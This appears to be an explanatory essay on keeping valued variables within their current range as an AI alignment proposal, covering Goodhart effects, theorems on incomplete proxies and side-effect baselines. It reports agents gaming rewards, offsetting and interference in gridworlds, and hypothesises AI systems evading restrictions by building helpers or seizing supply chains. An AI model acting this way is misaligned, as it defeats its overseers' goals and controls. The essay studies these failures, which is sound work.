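# Keeping the things people value within their current range: a proposal for AI alignment

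## The proposal and the problem it answers

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. This is difficult partly because people name one or two things in their instructions and take the rest for granted, and a system that pursues only what they named can wreck the rest. One proposal keeps the instruction short but restricts how the AI carries it out. The AI learns which quantities in the world people care about, adds similar quantities, and then does its task without pushing any of them outside its current range.

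The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem briefly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), in a passage that later writers keep quoting. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad. His argument does not require the machine to be conscious or hostile. He likened the problem to the stories of the genie and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The website Edge published the comment among its replies to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay that blamed the harm AI does more on a quasi-religious mythology around AI than on the algorithms.

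Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the remark with the example of an AI driving a car, instructed to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction omits a maximum speed, a maximum acceleration, the traffic rules, and the survival of the passengers and everyone else on the road. Ignoring any of these can save time, so an AI that considers only time has a reason to ignore them all.

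Human drivers who are told the same thing don't do this. Armstrong's explanation is that under ordinary conditions, the things people leave unsaid either rise and fall with the things they say or hardly change at all. For example, a beating heart usually goes with a living, healthy person, and an AI trained on thousands of normal airport runs would never have seen a driver kill the passengers. Both patterns become less reliable as the AI optimises harder and moves further from those conditions.

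Machine learning systems have already failed in small ways by taking their objectives too literally. *Law Informs Code* (2022), a paper on using law to align AI, quotes Russell's remark alongside several examples. One agent learned to kill itself at the end of a game's first level to avoid losing in the second. Another system earned its reward by only appearing to grasp a ball, although experienced researchers had designed its training with care. The paper concludes that any explicit reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour, will always miss something relevant. These two cases support that conclusion better than they support Russell's stronger claim, because neither involves an omitted variable being pushed to an extreme.

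### Terms

An *optimiser* is a process that searches through actions or designs for whatever scores best on some measure. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what counts as optimization, gives the example of a nail factory, which one might measure by how fast it makes nails relative to the cost of its inputs. A measure like this is a *proxy*, a measurable target that an optimiser uses in place of what people want.

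In the airport case, the *stated objective* is a quick journey, and the proxy is the number of minutes it takes. The *unstated objectives* are the other things the passenger wants but did not mention, such as arriving uninjured. A *valued variable* is any measurable quantity that people care about, mentioned or not, so journey time and injuries both count. A *free variable* is one that people do not care about for its own sake. Armstrong's examples are entropy and the level of carbon dioxide. People care about the level of carbon dioxide only because of some of its consequences. Leaving a free variable unrestricted is therefore safe only when the consequences people mind are also restricted.

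*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) presents a simple model in which a regulator has a true goal G(s), which assigns a value to each state s of the world. The regulator knows too little to act on G directly, so it selects the states in which a proxy M(s) reaches some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection destroys the statistical link between M and G that made M worth using.

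In *extremal Goodhart*, selection on the proxy pushes the world into states unlike those in which people observed the link between the proxy and the goal. The learned relationship can fail there because it was a simplification whose errors were small in familiar states but grow outside them, or because the world works differently in the new states. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned correctly at low altitude fails higher up.

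The car example illustrates both Russell's remark and extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary trips, quicker ones are mostly better. That pattern can't be relied on for a trip that takes a quarter of the usual time, because it requires speeds and accelerations that ordinary trips never involve. The proxy, travel time, can reach its extreme only if other variables reach theirs. The intuition behind the whole proposal is that bounding those other variables should keep the proxy in the range where it is still a useful measure. The bounds do less against other Goodhart effects. Whenever a proxy contains noise, choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. This happens both inside and outside the ordinary range, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable.

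### The proposal in exact form

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the variables that describe the world and M for the proxy. The AI has learned a list L, which contains the variables it has identified as valued together with variables that resemble them. Each variable i on the list has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, both taken from the values the variable has at present. The AI then chooses the course of action that will

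> maximise M(x₁, …, xₙ), subject to lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i in L.

Each pair of bounds is a *range constraint*. Variables on the list can vary within their bounds, and all others are unconstrained. When outcomes are uncertain, M becomes an expected value, and someone has to set the maximum acceptable chance of crossing a bound, since that chance will rarely be zero.

Suppose the AI in the car has learned from examples that injuries to passengers and pedestrians matter, but none of the examples involved a cyclist. Injuries to cyclists resemble the other two closely enough to be added to the list, so the AI keeps them within their present range too. The resemblance clause has to cover every important omission in this way.

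An improvement in M cannot compensate for violating a bound. For example, saving ten minutes cannot make up for a broken bone, as it could if injuries were one more term in a weighted sum. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) defends the same structure for current AI systems, in which privacy, legality and consent may need to act as hard or nearly hard constraints while the system optimises softer preferences, such as concision, among the remaining options. The paper also allows for the case in which no option meets the constraints.

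The proposal requires the AI to have a list of the things people value and two numbers for each. Learning a full account of human values would be a far larger task, because the AI would have to know how good every outcome is and how people trade one good against another. Minimising all change would restrain the AI from altering even things nobody cares about.

In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong objects that minimising change is "syntactic". A formula for staying close to a *baseline*, the state of the world to which the AI's effects are compared, contains no information about which effects are bad. He borrows two toy worlds from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi roll that a person wants to eat, and the AI should leave it on the belt. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will fall if left there, and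 the AI should take it off. An AI designed to restore the baseline might rescue the vase and then put it back on the belt. Armstrong suggests that an AI could tell the two cases apart by looking at what typically happens, since people often eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts.

Some methods penalise an AI for losing the ability to reach certain states, including the one it started from. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the starting state often cannot be recovered anyway, because some processes are irreversible. A range constraint avoids this problem in theory, because it allows an egg to stay broken so long as the supply of eggs stays normal.

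*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a different restriction that developers of language models already use, which is to keep the model's behaviour during later training close to that of its pretrained version. A range constraint limits what happens to the world rather than how the system behaves, so an AI could satisfy it through behaviour that no one has seen before.

### Where the idea comes from

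No single text appears to state the whole proposal, so the version above combines ideas from several sources. Russell supplied the problem. Armstrong distinguished stated objectives, unstated objectives and free variables, and hoped that an AI could work out the unstated objectives, partly by inferring what people want from how they behave. His project on conservative AI added the idea that an AI might learn what is acceptable from typical features of the world and how they vary together, before anyone has written down a full utility function.

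Armstrong expected the first version to be far too conservative and planned to loosen it afterwards. By 2022, when AXRP interviewed him for *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he had turned to the question of how a concept from familiar conditions should extend to unfamiliar ones. He said an AI need only extend the concepts to which human values are closely related. He also called asking a human to pick between candidate extensions a "practical stopgap", and thought the harder part was including the right candidate among the options. Both points apply to the resemblance clause, which is a rule for extending a list.

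The mathematically closest work is *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 conference paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. They describe the world by features, which the agent sorts into free features, which it may change, locked features, which it must never change, and unknown ones. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. The shortest path crosses a carpet and dirties it; other paths require moving boxes that may hold something fragile, or opening a door. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked and computes the highest-reward plan in which no locked feature ever changes. If no such plan exists, or the plan is needlessly slow, the robot asks its user about a few features, chosen to minimize the worst-case loss from asking about the wrong ones. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, from the same group,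 keeps the same three categories.

Zhang and colleagues mention that a user might allow a feature to change only within restricted values, so that the robot could move a box a short distance and no further. This is a range constraint, but they set it aside for simplicity. Their approach differs from the range proposal in two other ways. For most of their analysis, they assume that the robot can't infer anything about one feature from an answer about another, whereas the proposal's resemblance clause depends on such inferences. Their robot also leaves alone anything it is unsure about, while an AI under the range proposal may change anything not on its list. The proposal therefore permits more useful work than theirs but is more vulnerable to gaps in the list.

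Other work restricts the list to a particular kind of thing. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) would have an AI learn to recognise plans that endanger a limited set of rights. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being but may shift that person's preferences and beliefs only within limits. If a range proposal ignored preferences and beliefs, an AI could easily satisfy people by changing what they want.

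### Five premises

The case for the proposal needs all of the following to be true.

1. **Strong optimisation pushes omitted valued variables to extremes.** Otherwise the bounds guard against a danger that seldom arises. Russell wrote "often", and Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, grants that the claim is not immediately obvious. He finds it likely where an AI maximises or minimises something to an unusual degree, and less clear where the variables need only take plausible values.

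2. **A range that separates ordinary from extreme exists, and someone can measure it.** A bound needs a period, a place and a unit. Holding a city's average income steady, for example, protects no particular resident.

3. **The AI can learn the valued variables, and resemblance covers those it misses.** Engineering experience is discouraging about lists that people write by hand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports on BCOOLER, an AI controller for the cooling plant of commercial buildings. Its developers found it easy to tell whether a given situation broke a constraint and hard to enumerate all the constraints in advance, even with the help of facility managers who knew the plant. A gap also invites what *Negative Human Rights* discusses as the nearest unblocked strategy: when a constraint blocks the best plan, the AI may take the closest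 plan that respects the constraint's letter and violates its spirit. The resemblance clause would have to catch those neighbouring plans as well.

4. **The constraint gives the AI no new reason for dangerous behaviour.** An AI that must keep a quantity within bounds has some reason to control whatever might disturb it. In Armstrong's example of a widget-making AI whose reward falls as output varies, the drive to reduce that variation could lead it to take over its own supply chains.

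5. **The current range is acceptable and leaves room for useful work.** Armstrong's hypothetical super-surgeon might hurt its patients so that pain after operations stays at its usual level. Present levels of disease and poverty are also current ranges, and an AI that respected them faithfully would be barred from some of the work people most want done. Even where the range is fine, many bounds together can leave nothing to do. BCOOLER's constraints interacted in ways its developers had not expected, and in some control cycles the filters removed every available action, so the engineers had to find the conflicting constraints and work out a fix with Trane, their partner on the project.

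## Why variables left out of the objective go to extremes

Russell's observation that an optimiser tends to set omitted variables to extreme values is easiest to see in linear programming. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour a week to divide between production and safety checks, and the manager's objective counts only production. The highest-scoring plan is 100 hours of production and no checks. Adding checks to the objective doesn't necessarily change this. If an hour of checks counts for 0.9 and an hour of production for 1, the highest-scoring plan is still 100 and 0, because each hour moved from checks to production adds 0.1, however many hours have already been moved.

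The same reasoning works for any number of variables. A linear objective rises at a constant rate in some direction, so the best point cannot be in the interior of the feasible region (the set of states that the limits allow). An optimiser can move in that direction until it reaches a limit, then move along that limit until it reaches another, and finish at a corner. With n variables, a corner is a point where n limits hold exactly. If m of the limits are shared between variables, like the workshop's 100 hours, and the rest are lower and upper bounds on single variables, then at least n − m variables are at one of their bounds at any corner. A problem with 1,000 variables and 10 shared limits therefore has a best solution in which at least 990 variables are at their lower or upper bound.

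Russell is right to say "often" rather than "always". The colour of the workshop's walls neither affects the score nor uses up labour, so optimising the score doesn't push it in any direction. Most real problems are also not linear. If each further unit of a variable takes more resources than the last, the best plan usually mixes the variables in the objective, but the omitted variables can still go to extremes.

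### A model of incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a version of this for curved problems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, numbers that each measure something a person wants more of. The person's true utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

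The person can't list everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the robot has settled but some attribute missing from the proxy is still above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute a little frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged. The robot could then use those resources to raise the proxy by increasing an attribute it includes, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had settled.

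This also helps explain extremal Goodhart. An omitted attribute may have risen and fallen with the proxy in all past observations, but once the robot runs out of easier ways to raise the proxy, it gains more by diverting resources from that attribute. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* with the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Research improves at first. Later the department starts to publish variations on the same paper, because originality and significance take time that could go into more publications.

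Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Neth gives a case in which it is the best state available. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The optimiser drives x to its lower bound. Someone who knew the true utility would do the same, because giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the result is certain to be bad. For every level of utility u, the set of states that the available resources allow and that have utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. The condition ignores the lower bounds. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world must either exceed the available resources or be undesirable. Neth's example doesn't meet the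 condition because one can keep giving up x for y indefinitely without becoming worse off.

If the condition holds, completely optimising any incomplete proxy will bring utility down to or below any chosen level u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Consider all the feasible states with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above that of all these states. A robot that optimises completely must therefore end up in a state with utility below u. If the condition fails, a robot could completely optimise at least one incomplete proxy without such a fall in utility.

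Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the marginal cost of an attribute never approaches zero.

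### Four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also eventually produces a net loss.

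A numerical example shows how range constraints would change this. Suppose every attribute has a lower bound of zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order above. Revenue and engagement quality are low, diversity and well-being are high, and utility is 16. This state uses all the available resources, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100.

Optimising only revenue and engagement quality leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. If diversity and well-being fall at the same rate, utility first climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, then falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1). All of the net loss comes after that point, while the proxy rises by only one per cent, from 14 to 14.14.

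Now suppose a range constraint keeps diversity and well-being at 6 or more. The optimiser ends at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a utility of 19.5. If the constraint covers only diversity, because nobody realised that well-being mattered, the optimiser ends at (5.66, 5.66, 6, 0), with a utility of 17.3, still higher than at the start.

That last result depends on adding the attributes. A sum implies that people would accept any loss of well-being in return for enough revenue. If utility is instead the product of the four attributes, no amount of revenue makes up for the complete loss of well-being.

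| Rule for the optimiser | Final state | Utility as a sum | Utility as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation (starting state) | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 49 |
| Nothing protected | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 |
| Diversity held at 6 or more | (5.66, 5.66, 6, 0) | 17.3 | 0 |
| Diversity and well-being held at 6 or more | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 19.5 | 504 |
| Best possible state | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 625 |

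When utility is the product of the two attributes, protecting both raises it tenfold, while protecting only one is no better than protecting neither. So leaving out one variable is disastrous when the things people value can't substitute for each other, though it does little harm when they can. Many real cases fall between the two, but some are close to the product, such as Armstrong's airport example, where arriving early doesn't compensate a passenger for dying on the way.

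Any shared lower bound between 1 and 7 on diversity and well-being leaves people better off than at the start, whether utility is a sum or a product. This is partly due to the symmetry of the example, but it suggests that including the right variables matters more than setting their bounds precisely. Even with a bound, diversity and well-being both end at exactly 6, the worst value allowed, because lowering them still improves the optimiser's objective.

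### Leaving the rest alone, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values, it equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. This result is the closest thing to a proof in favour of the range proposal.

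It doesn't carry over exactly, because a range lets the attributes move. In the example, the robot can't raise revenue or engagement quality without taking resources from something else, so a complete freeze would leave it with nothing to do. Letting diversity and well-being each fall from 7 to 6 gives it room to act while limiting the loss. When utility is a sum, people lose at most 2 points from those two attributes, so any rise of more than 2 in the proxy leaves them better off. Here the proxy rises by 5.5 and utility by 3.5. Wider ranges weaken this guarantee, and when utility is a product, a small fall in one attribute can greatly reduce it.

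Whether it freezes attributes or keeps them within a range, the robot has to know which ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large, unknown set of attributes, and they expect this to remain a difficulty for work on limiting an AI's impact.

Their other remedy is to let the human intervene at regular intervals, either to replace the proxy or to switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a badly behaved robot might destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before the human could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*. The supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), explains that such a robot may lower unmentioned attributes as a side effect of raising the proxy, but doesn't lower them for no purpose.

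Under this assumption, the human should build the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. In the four-attribute example, where utility is a sum, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers therefore chose the right proxy, and small steps in its direction are sure to help. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the same proxy has become harmful, so the designers were wrong to keep it.

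Updating the proxy in this way doesn't always reach the best state. If the robot took resources only from diversity, the guarantee would end at about (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where utility is 19.4 and moving some resources from well-being to the other three attributes would still raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot freezes the rest, and the process converges on the best possible state. The proof needs further assumptions about the shapes of U and C. In practice, the robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond and not obstruct their corrections.

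Neth objects that the method requires someone to measure the sensitivity of every attribute in every state, which means measuring true utility. Anyone who could do that would not need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding rule, to stop optimising when things start to get worse. Even this requires people to notice the decline, although its effects may arrive late, and to work out whether the AI caused it. A range constraint needs less information than the sensitivity method because the AI has to measure the protected attributes but not how much each is worth. Unlike the stopping rule, it also acts before the decline.

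### When the argument fails

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that lowering an omitted attribute frees resources the robot can use to increase the proxy. A program that schedules trains, for example, gains nothing by making hospital food worse. The model rules out such cases by making every attribute draw on one common budget. This assumption poorly describes a system with a narrow task and few means of acting on the world, but it becomes more accurate as the system gains access to more of the world, because energy, land, money and human attention have many uses.

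The model also assumes that more of every attribute is better. This isn't true of room temperature, since people dislike both heat and cold, but the model can still cover it if the attribute is closeness to a comfortable temperature. A lower bound on closeness then sets both a lower and an upper bound on temperature. The theorems support upper bounds only where too much of something is bad, so they give no reason to cap diversity or well-being at present levels.

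Even when attributes compete, the harm depends on how far the omitted ones can fall. If the lower bound in the four-attribute example were 1 instead of 0, optimising revenue and engagement quality without any protection would end at (7, 7, 1, 1), which is as good as the start. Neth criticises Theorem 2 because it shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. A range constraint in effect replaces the natural lower bound with a higher one, so it changes the condition on which the theorem depends.

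Neth also considers the compactness condition too strict. It excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, yet optimising a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

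The four-attribute example satisfies Actual Balance when utility is a product, because any state without diversity scores 0, compared with 49 at the start. It doesn't when utility is a sum, because a state without diversity can score 17.3 if the other three attributes are equal, which is above the starting score of 16. Unprotected optimisation still did harm with the sum, because it removed both diversity and well-being. Actual Balance therefore guarantees a loss, but a loss can also happen without it.

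Whether people lose also depends on where they start. In another of Neth's examples, a person's utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and an optimiser that maximises only happiness leaves them with a utility of about 4.25. That is a large loss for someone who began with 3 of each, a utility of 6, and a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each, a utility of 4.

These results all concern proxies that omit something. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) adapt the model to a proxy that includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the AI's best plan may sacrifice satisfaction completely. A state is efficient if no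 attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that a proxy of this kind can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some efficient state is that bad.

The same thing can happen to the recommender. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality ten times the weight of diversity and well-being. The optimiser sets the first two to 7.04 each and the other two to 0.70 each, and utility as a sum falls to 15.5, below its starting value. Holding diversity and well-being at 6 or more again gives 19.5. So range constraints can also correct for bad weights, without the AI having to learn the right ones.

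### How much optimisation, and how much error

The theorems apply to a robot that optimises its proxy completely. They don't show how quickly harm arrives, or whether a real system would ever optimise that far. There is some evidence that the pattern also occurs in practice. Neth cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who observed similar curves, rising and then falling, when they trained AI systems by reinforcement learning against a simplified model of reward.

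Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the most drastic form of the claim, that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this *extinction-level Goodhart's law* and take no position on whether it is true. They consider this version weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, which may be unattainable, so even someone who thinks AI poses little danger could accept it. A quantitative version would have to estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause harm and how that amount depends on the goal.

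The difference matters for premise 1. Perhaps every faulty goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, but that level varies between goals and is usually far beyond what any real system can reach. The claim that a single attainable level is dangerous for all of them is much stronger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support only the weaker claim. In the recommender example, the proxy was still beneficial at 99 per cent of its maximum, so a slightly less thorough optimiser would have needed no constraint.

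El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends critically on how common very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are. Frequent large gaps make it more likely that optimisation will damage the goal, rather than merely stop helping. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* reaches a similar conclusion for a proxy equal to true utility plus random noise. Optimisation fails when extreme values are sufficiently more common in the noise than in utility, but not when extreme noise is rare enough. One reviewer considered it implausible that the noise would be independent of utility. The two are clearly dependent when the proxy omits attributes that contribute to utility, because the gap between the proxy and utility then consists of those attributes, and the optimiser lowers them to raise the proxy.

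In principle, small errors in the objective can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy slightly rewards reaching an intermediate goal. The highest-scoring policy stays there permanently, because going on to the final goal means spending a long time in a state that earns little reward. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states form a bounded, continuous space, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how closely and how often the designers require it to agree with human values. They build one by adding a narrow spike to the true value function at the worst possible state. They concede that such a proxy isn't natural and that their proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce a catastrophic one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that, given what the designers want, the proxy is independent of the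 environment in which the AI will act. This assumption bears on likelihood because designers in that position can't remove the particular errors that the environment will let the AI exploit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which picks an action from the best few per cent instead of the very best. A range constraint limits which states the optimiser can reach rather than how strongly it optimises. It would exclude the spike if the worst state lay outside the permitted ranges. In the recommender example, it worked without anyone knowing the turning point. But it does not protect against strong optimisation through variables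 missing from the list, where a weaker optimiser would still do less damage.

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a simple model can settle the larger question. They reconstruct the argument for extinction in four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. Second, a faulty goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can dismantle almost anything for resources. Third, extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI will by default get around restrictions on its actions. They also work out what a model would need to test each step. For instance, it can't treat human happiness as a basic quantity, because the first step is about how hard happiness is to define.

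By this standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't test the extinction claim, because well-being is simply one of its coordinates. It can test the narrower claim about resources that premise 1 requires. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all their conditions would be too complex to prove things about rigorously, while experiments might require building the systems in question.

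Their fourth step also applies to range constraints. They imagine a robot that people have ordered to stay inside a chalk circle, and it uses some of its own parts to build a helper outside. A range constraint is less vulnerable to this workaround than a chalk line if the AI uses the constraint to choose between plans, because the AI would reject any plan in which it expected the helper to push a listed variable out of range. But it would have no reason to reject a plan in which the helper damaged only unlisted variables.

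## What counts as the current range of a variable

In the recommender example, the bounds were set in advance, with diversity and well-being required to stay at 6 or more. A real AI would need a way to determine its bounds. The range a variable "now occupies" could mean today's value plus a margin, the spread of its past values, or the values it would take if the AI did nothing. These definitions often disagree, and each one fails in ordinary situations.

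### Today's value plus a margin

Suppose a household AI must keep everything the family cares about within 5 per cent of today's value, and one of those things is their daughter's height. She is 120 cm tall, so the upper bound is 126 cm. She will reach it in about a year, and from then on the AI can satisfy the constraint only by stopping her growth. A wider margin would only delay the problem.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) produced this kind of behaviour in a simulated agent and called it *interference*. They modelled the sushi restaurant described earlier as a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the person's dish off the belt.

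At each step the agent's score is r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for d is *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it is for the agent to reach each possible state than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can't reach any state in which the dish still exists. If the baseline is the starting state, this counts as damage, even though the agent didn't cause it.

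The penalty did more harm than good. The penalised agent learned to take the dish off the belt, which scores 0 on a scale where ideal behaviour scores 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

Choosing a different variable would avoid this failure. Eating a dish is a drastic change if the AI tracks whether that dish exists, but normal if it tracks how many dishes people eat per hour. However, the AI can't learn the usual range of a rate from a single observation, so it would need past data.

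### The spread in past data

Suppose the AI keeps each variable within the middle 95 per cent of its values over the past ten years. This range allows for ordinary ups and downs, but not for trends. The world's population has grown every year for decades, so next year's population would exceed the upper bound even if the AI did nothing.

The length of the record also matters. A record of death rates from infectious disease that starts in 1900 includes the influenza pandemic of 1918, so bounds set at the highest and lowest values would permit another pandemic as deadly. Leaving out the most extreme years would exclude the pandemic, but if the death rate from a disease has declined steadily, it would also exclude the most recent years, when the rate was lowest. Today's rate could then be below the lower bound.

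Someone must also decide whether to update the range. A fixed range goes out of date, but a range recalculated from recent data will reflect the AI's own effects. For example, if the range is 2 per cent either side of last year's value, the AI can reduce a variable by 2 per cent every year. After 35 years, the variable could be at less than half its original value without ever having left its range.

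### The world without the AI

The AI could instead forecast what would happen without it and keep each variable close to that forecast. The forecast would include the daughter's growth, so the AI would have no reason to prevent it. In the sushi restaurant, every penalty that used this forecast as its baseline produced close to ideal behaviour.

This baseline causes trouble when the AI's task is to change what would otherwise happen. In the vase world, Krakovna and her co-authors gave the agent 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent received a penalty for as long as the vase stayed whole. It therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*.

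A range constraint can create the same incentive. A medical AI that cures many patients may push survival above the range forecast for a world without the AI, which gives it a reason to let other patients die. Exempting survival from the constraint wouldn't fully solve this, because the cures also affect other variables, such as the cost of pensions.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The table gives Krakovna and colleagues' results for the version of relative reachability that also accounts for how long the agent needs to reach each state.

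| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| World in which the agent never acted | Yes | No |
| Doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes |

Researchers still use stepwise inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each effect only once and gives no penalty for doing nothing. But it has difficulty with delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole immediately afterwards, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing wouldn't save it. So the agent has to simulate both acting and doing nothing far enough ahead to see the difference.

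Doing nothing is also not always a safe default. Krakovna and her co-authors give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where the car would crash if the AI did nothing. The baseline is then a crash, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy: the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

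Some offsetting is desirable. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), gives the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it before leaving. Under stepwise inaction, the robot has no reason to close the door, because doing nothing would leave it open.

For a range constraint, stepwise inaction also brings back the problem of slow drift. A penalty applies to every step away from the baseline, but if the AI redraws its ranges around each state it reaches, it can move the same distance again without violating the constraint.

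### Twenty billion questions

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) want an AI to pursue a simple goal without changing anything important. Anything the AI does will rearrange atoms, so they need to distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Their method, which they call "twenty billion questions", compares the world with and without the AI across a vast number of variables.

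1. **Choose the variables.** The list should contain millions or even billions of large-scale quantities that are as different from each other as possible. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be on the list, because it directly reveals whether the AI is running. The consumption of the whole county can be, if the AI's share is lost in the noise.

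2. **Sort the values into bins.** Air pressures that differ by a tiny amount, for example, go into the same bin. Two worlds count as the same if they fall into the same bin for every variable. Each combination of bins is a *cell*, and even ten variables with ten bins each give ten billion cells.

3. **Estimate the probabilities.** The AI estimates how likely each cell is if it has been turned on (X) and if it hasn't (¬X). The second estimate makes sense only if the AI might really have stayed off. They therefore imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks it.

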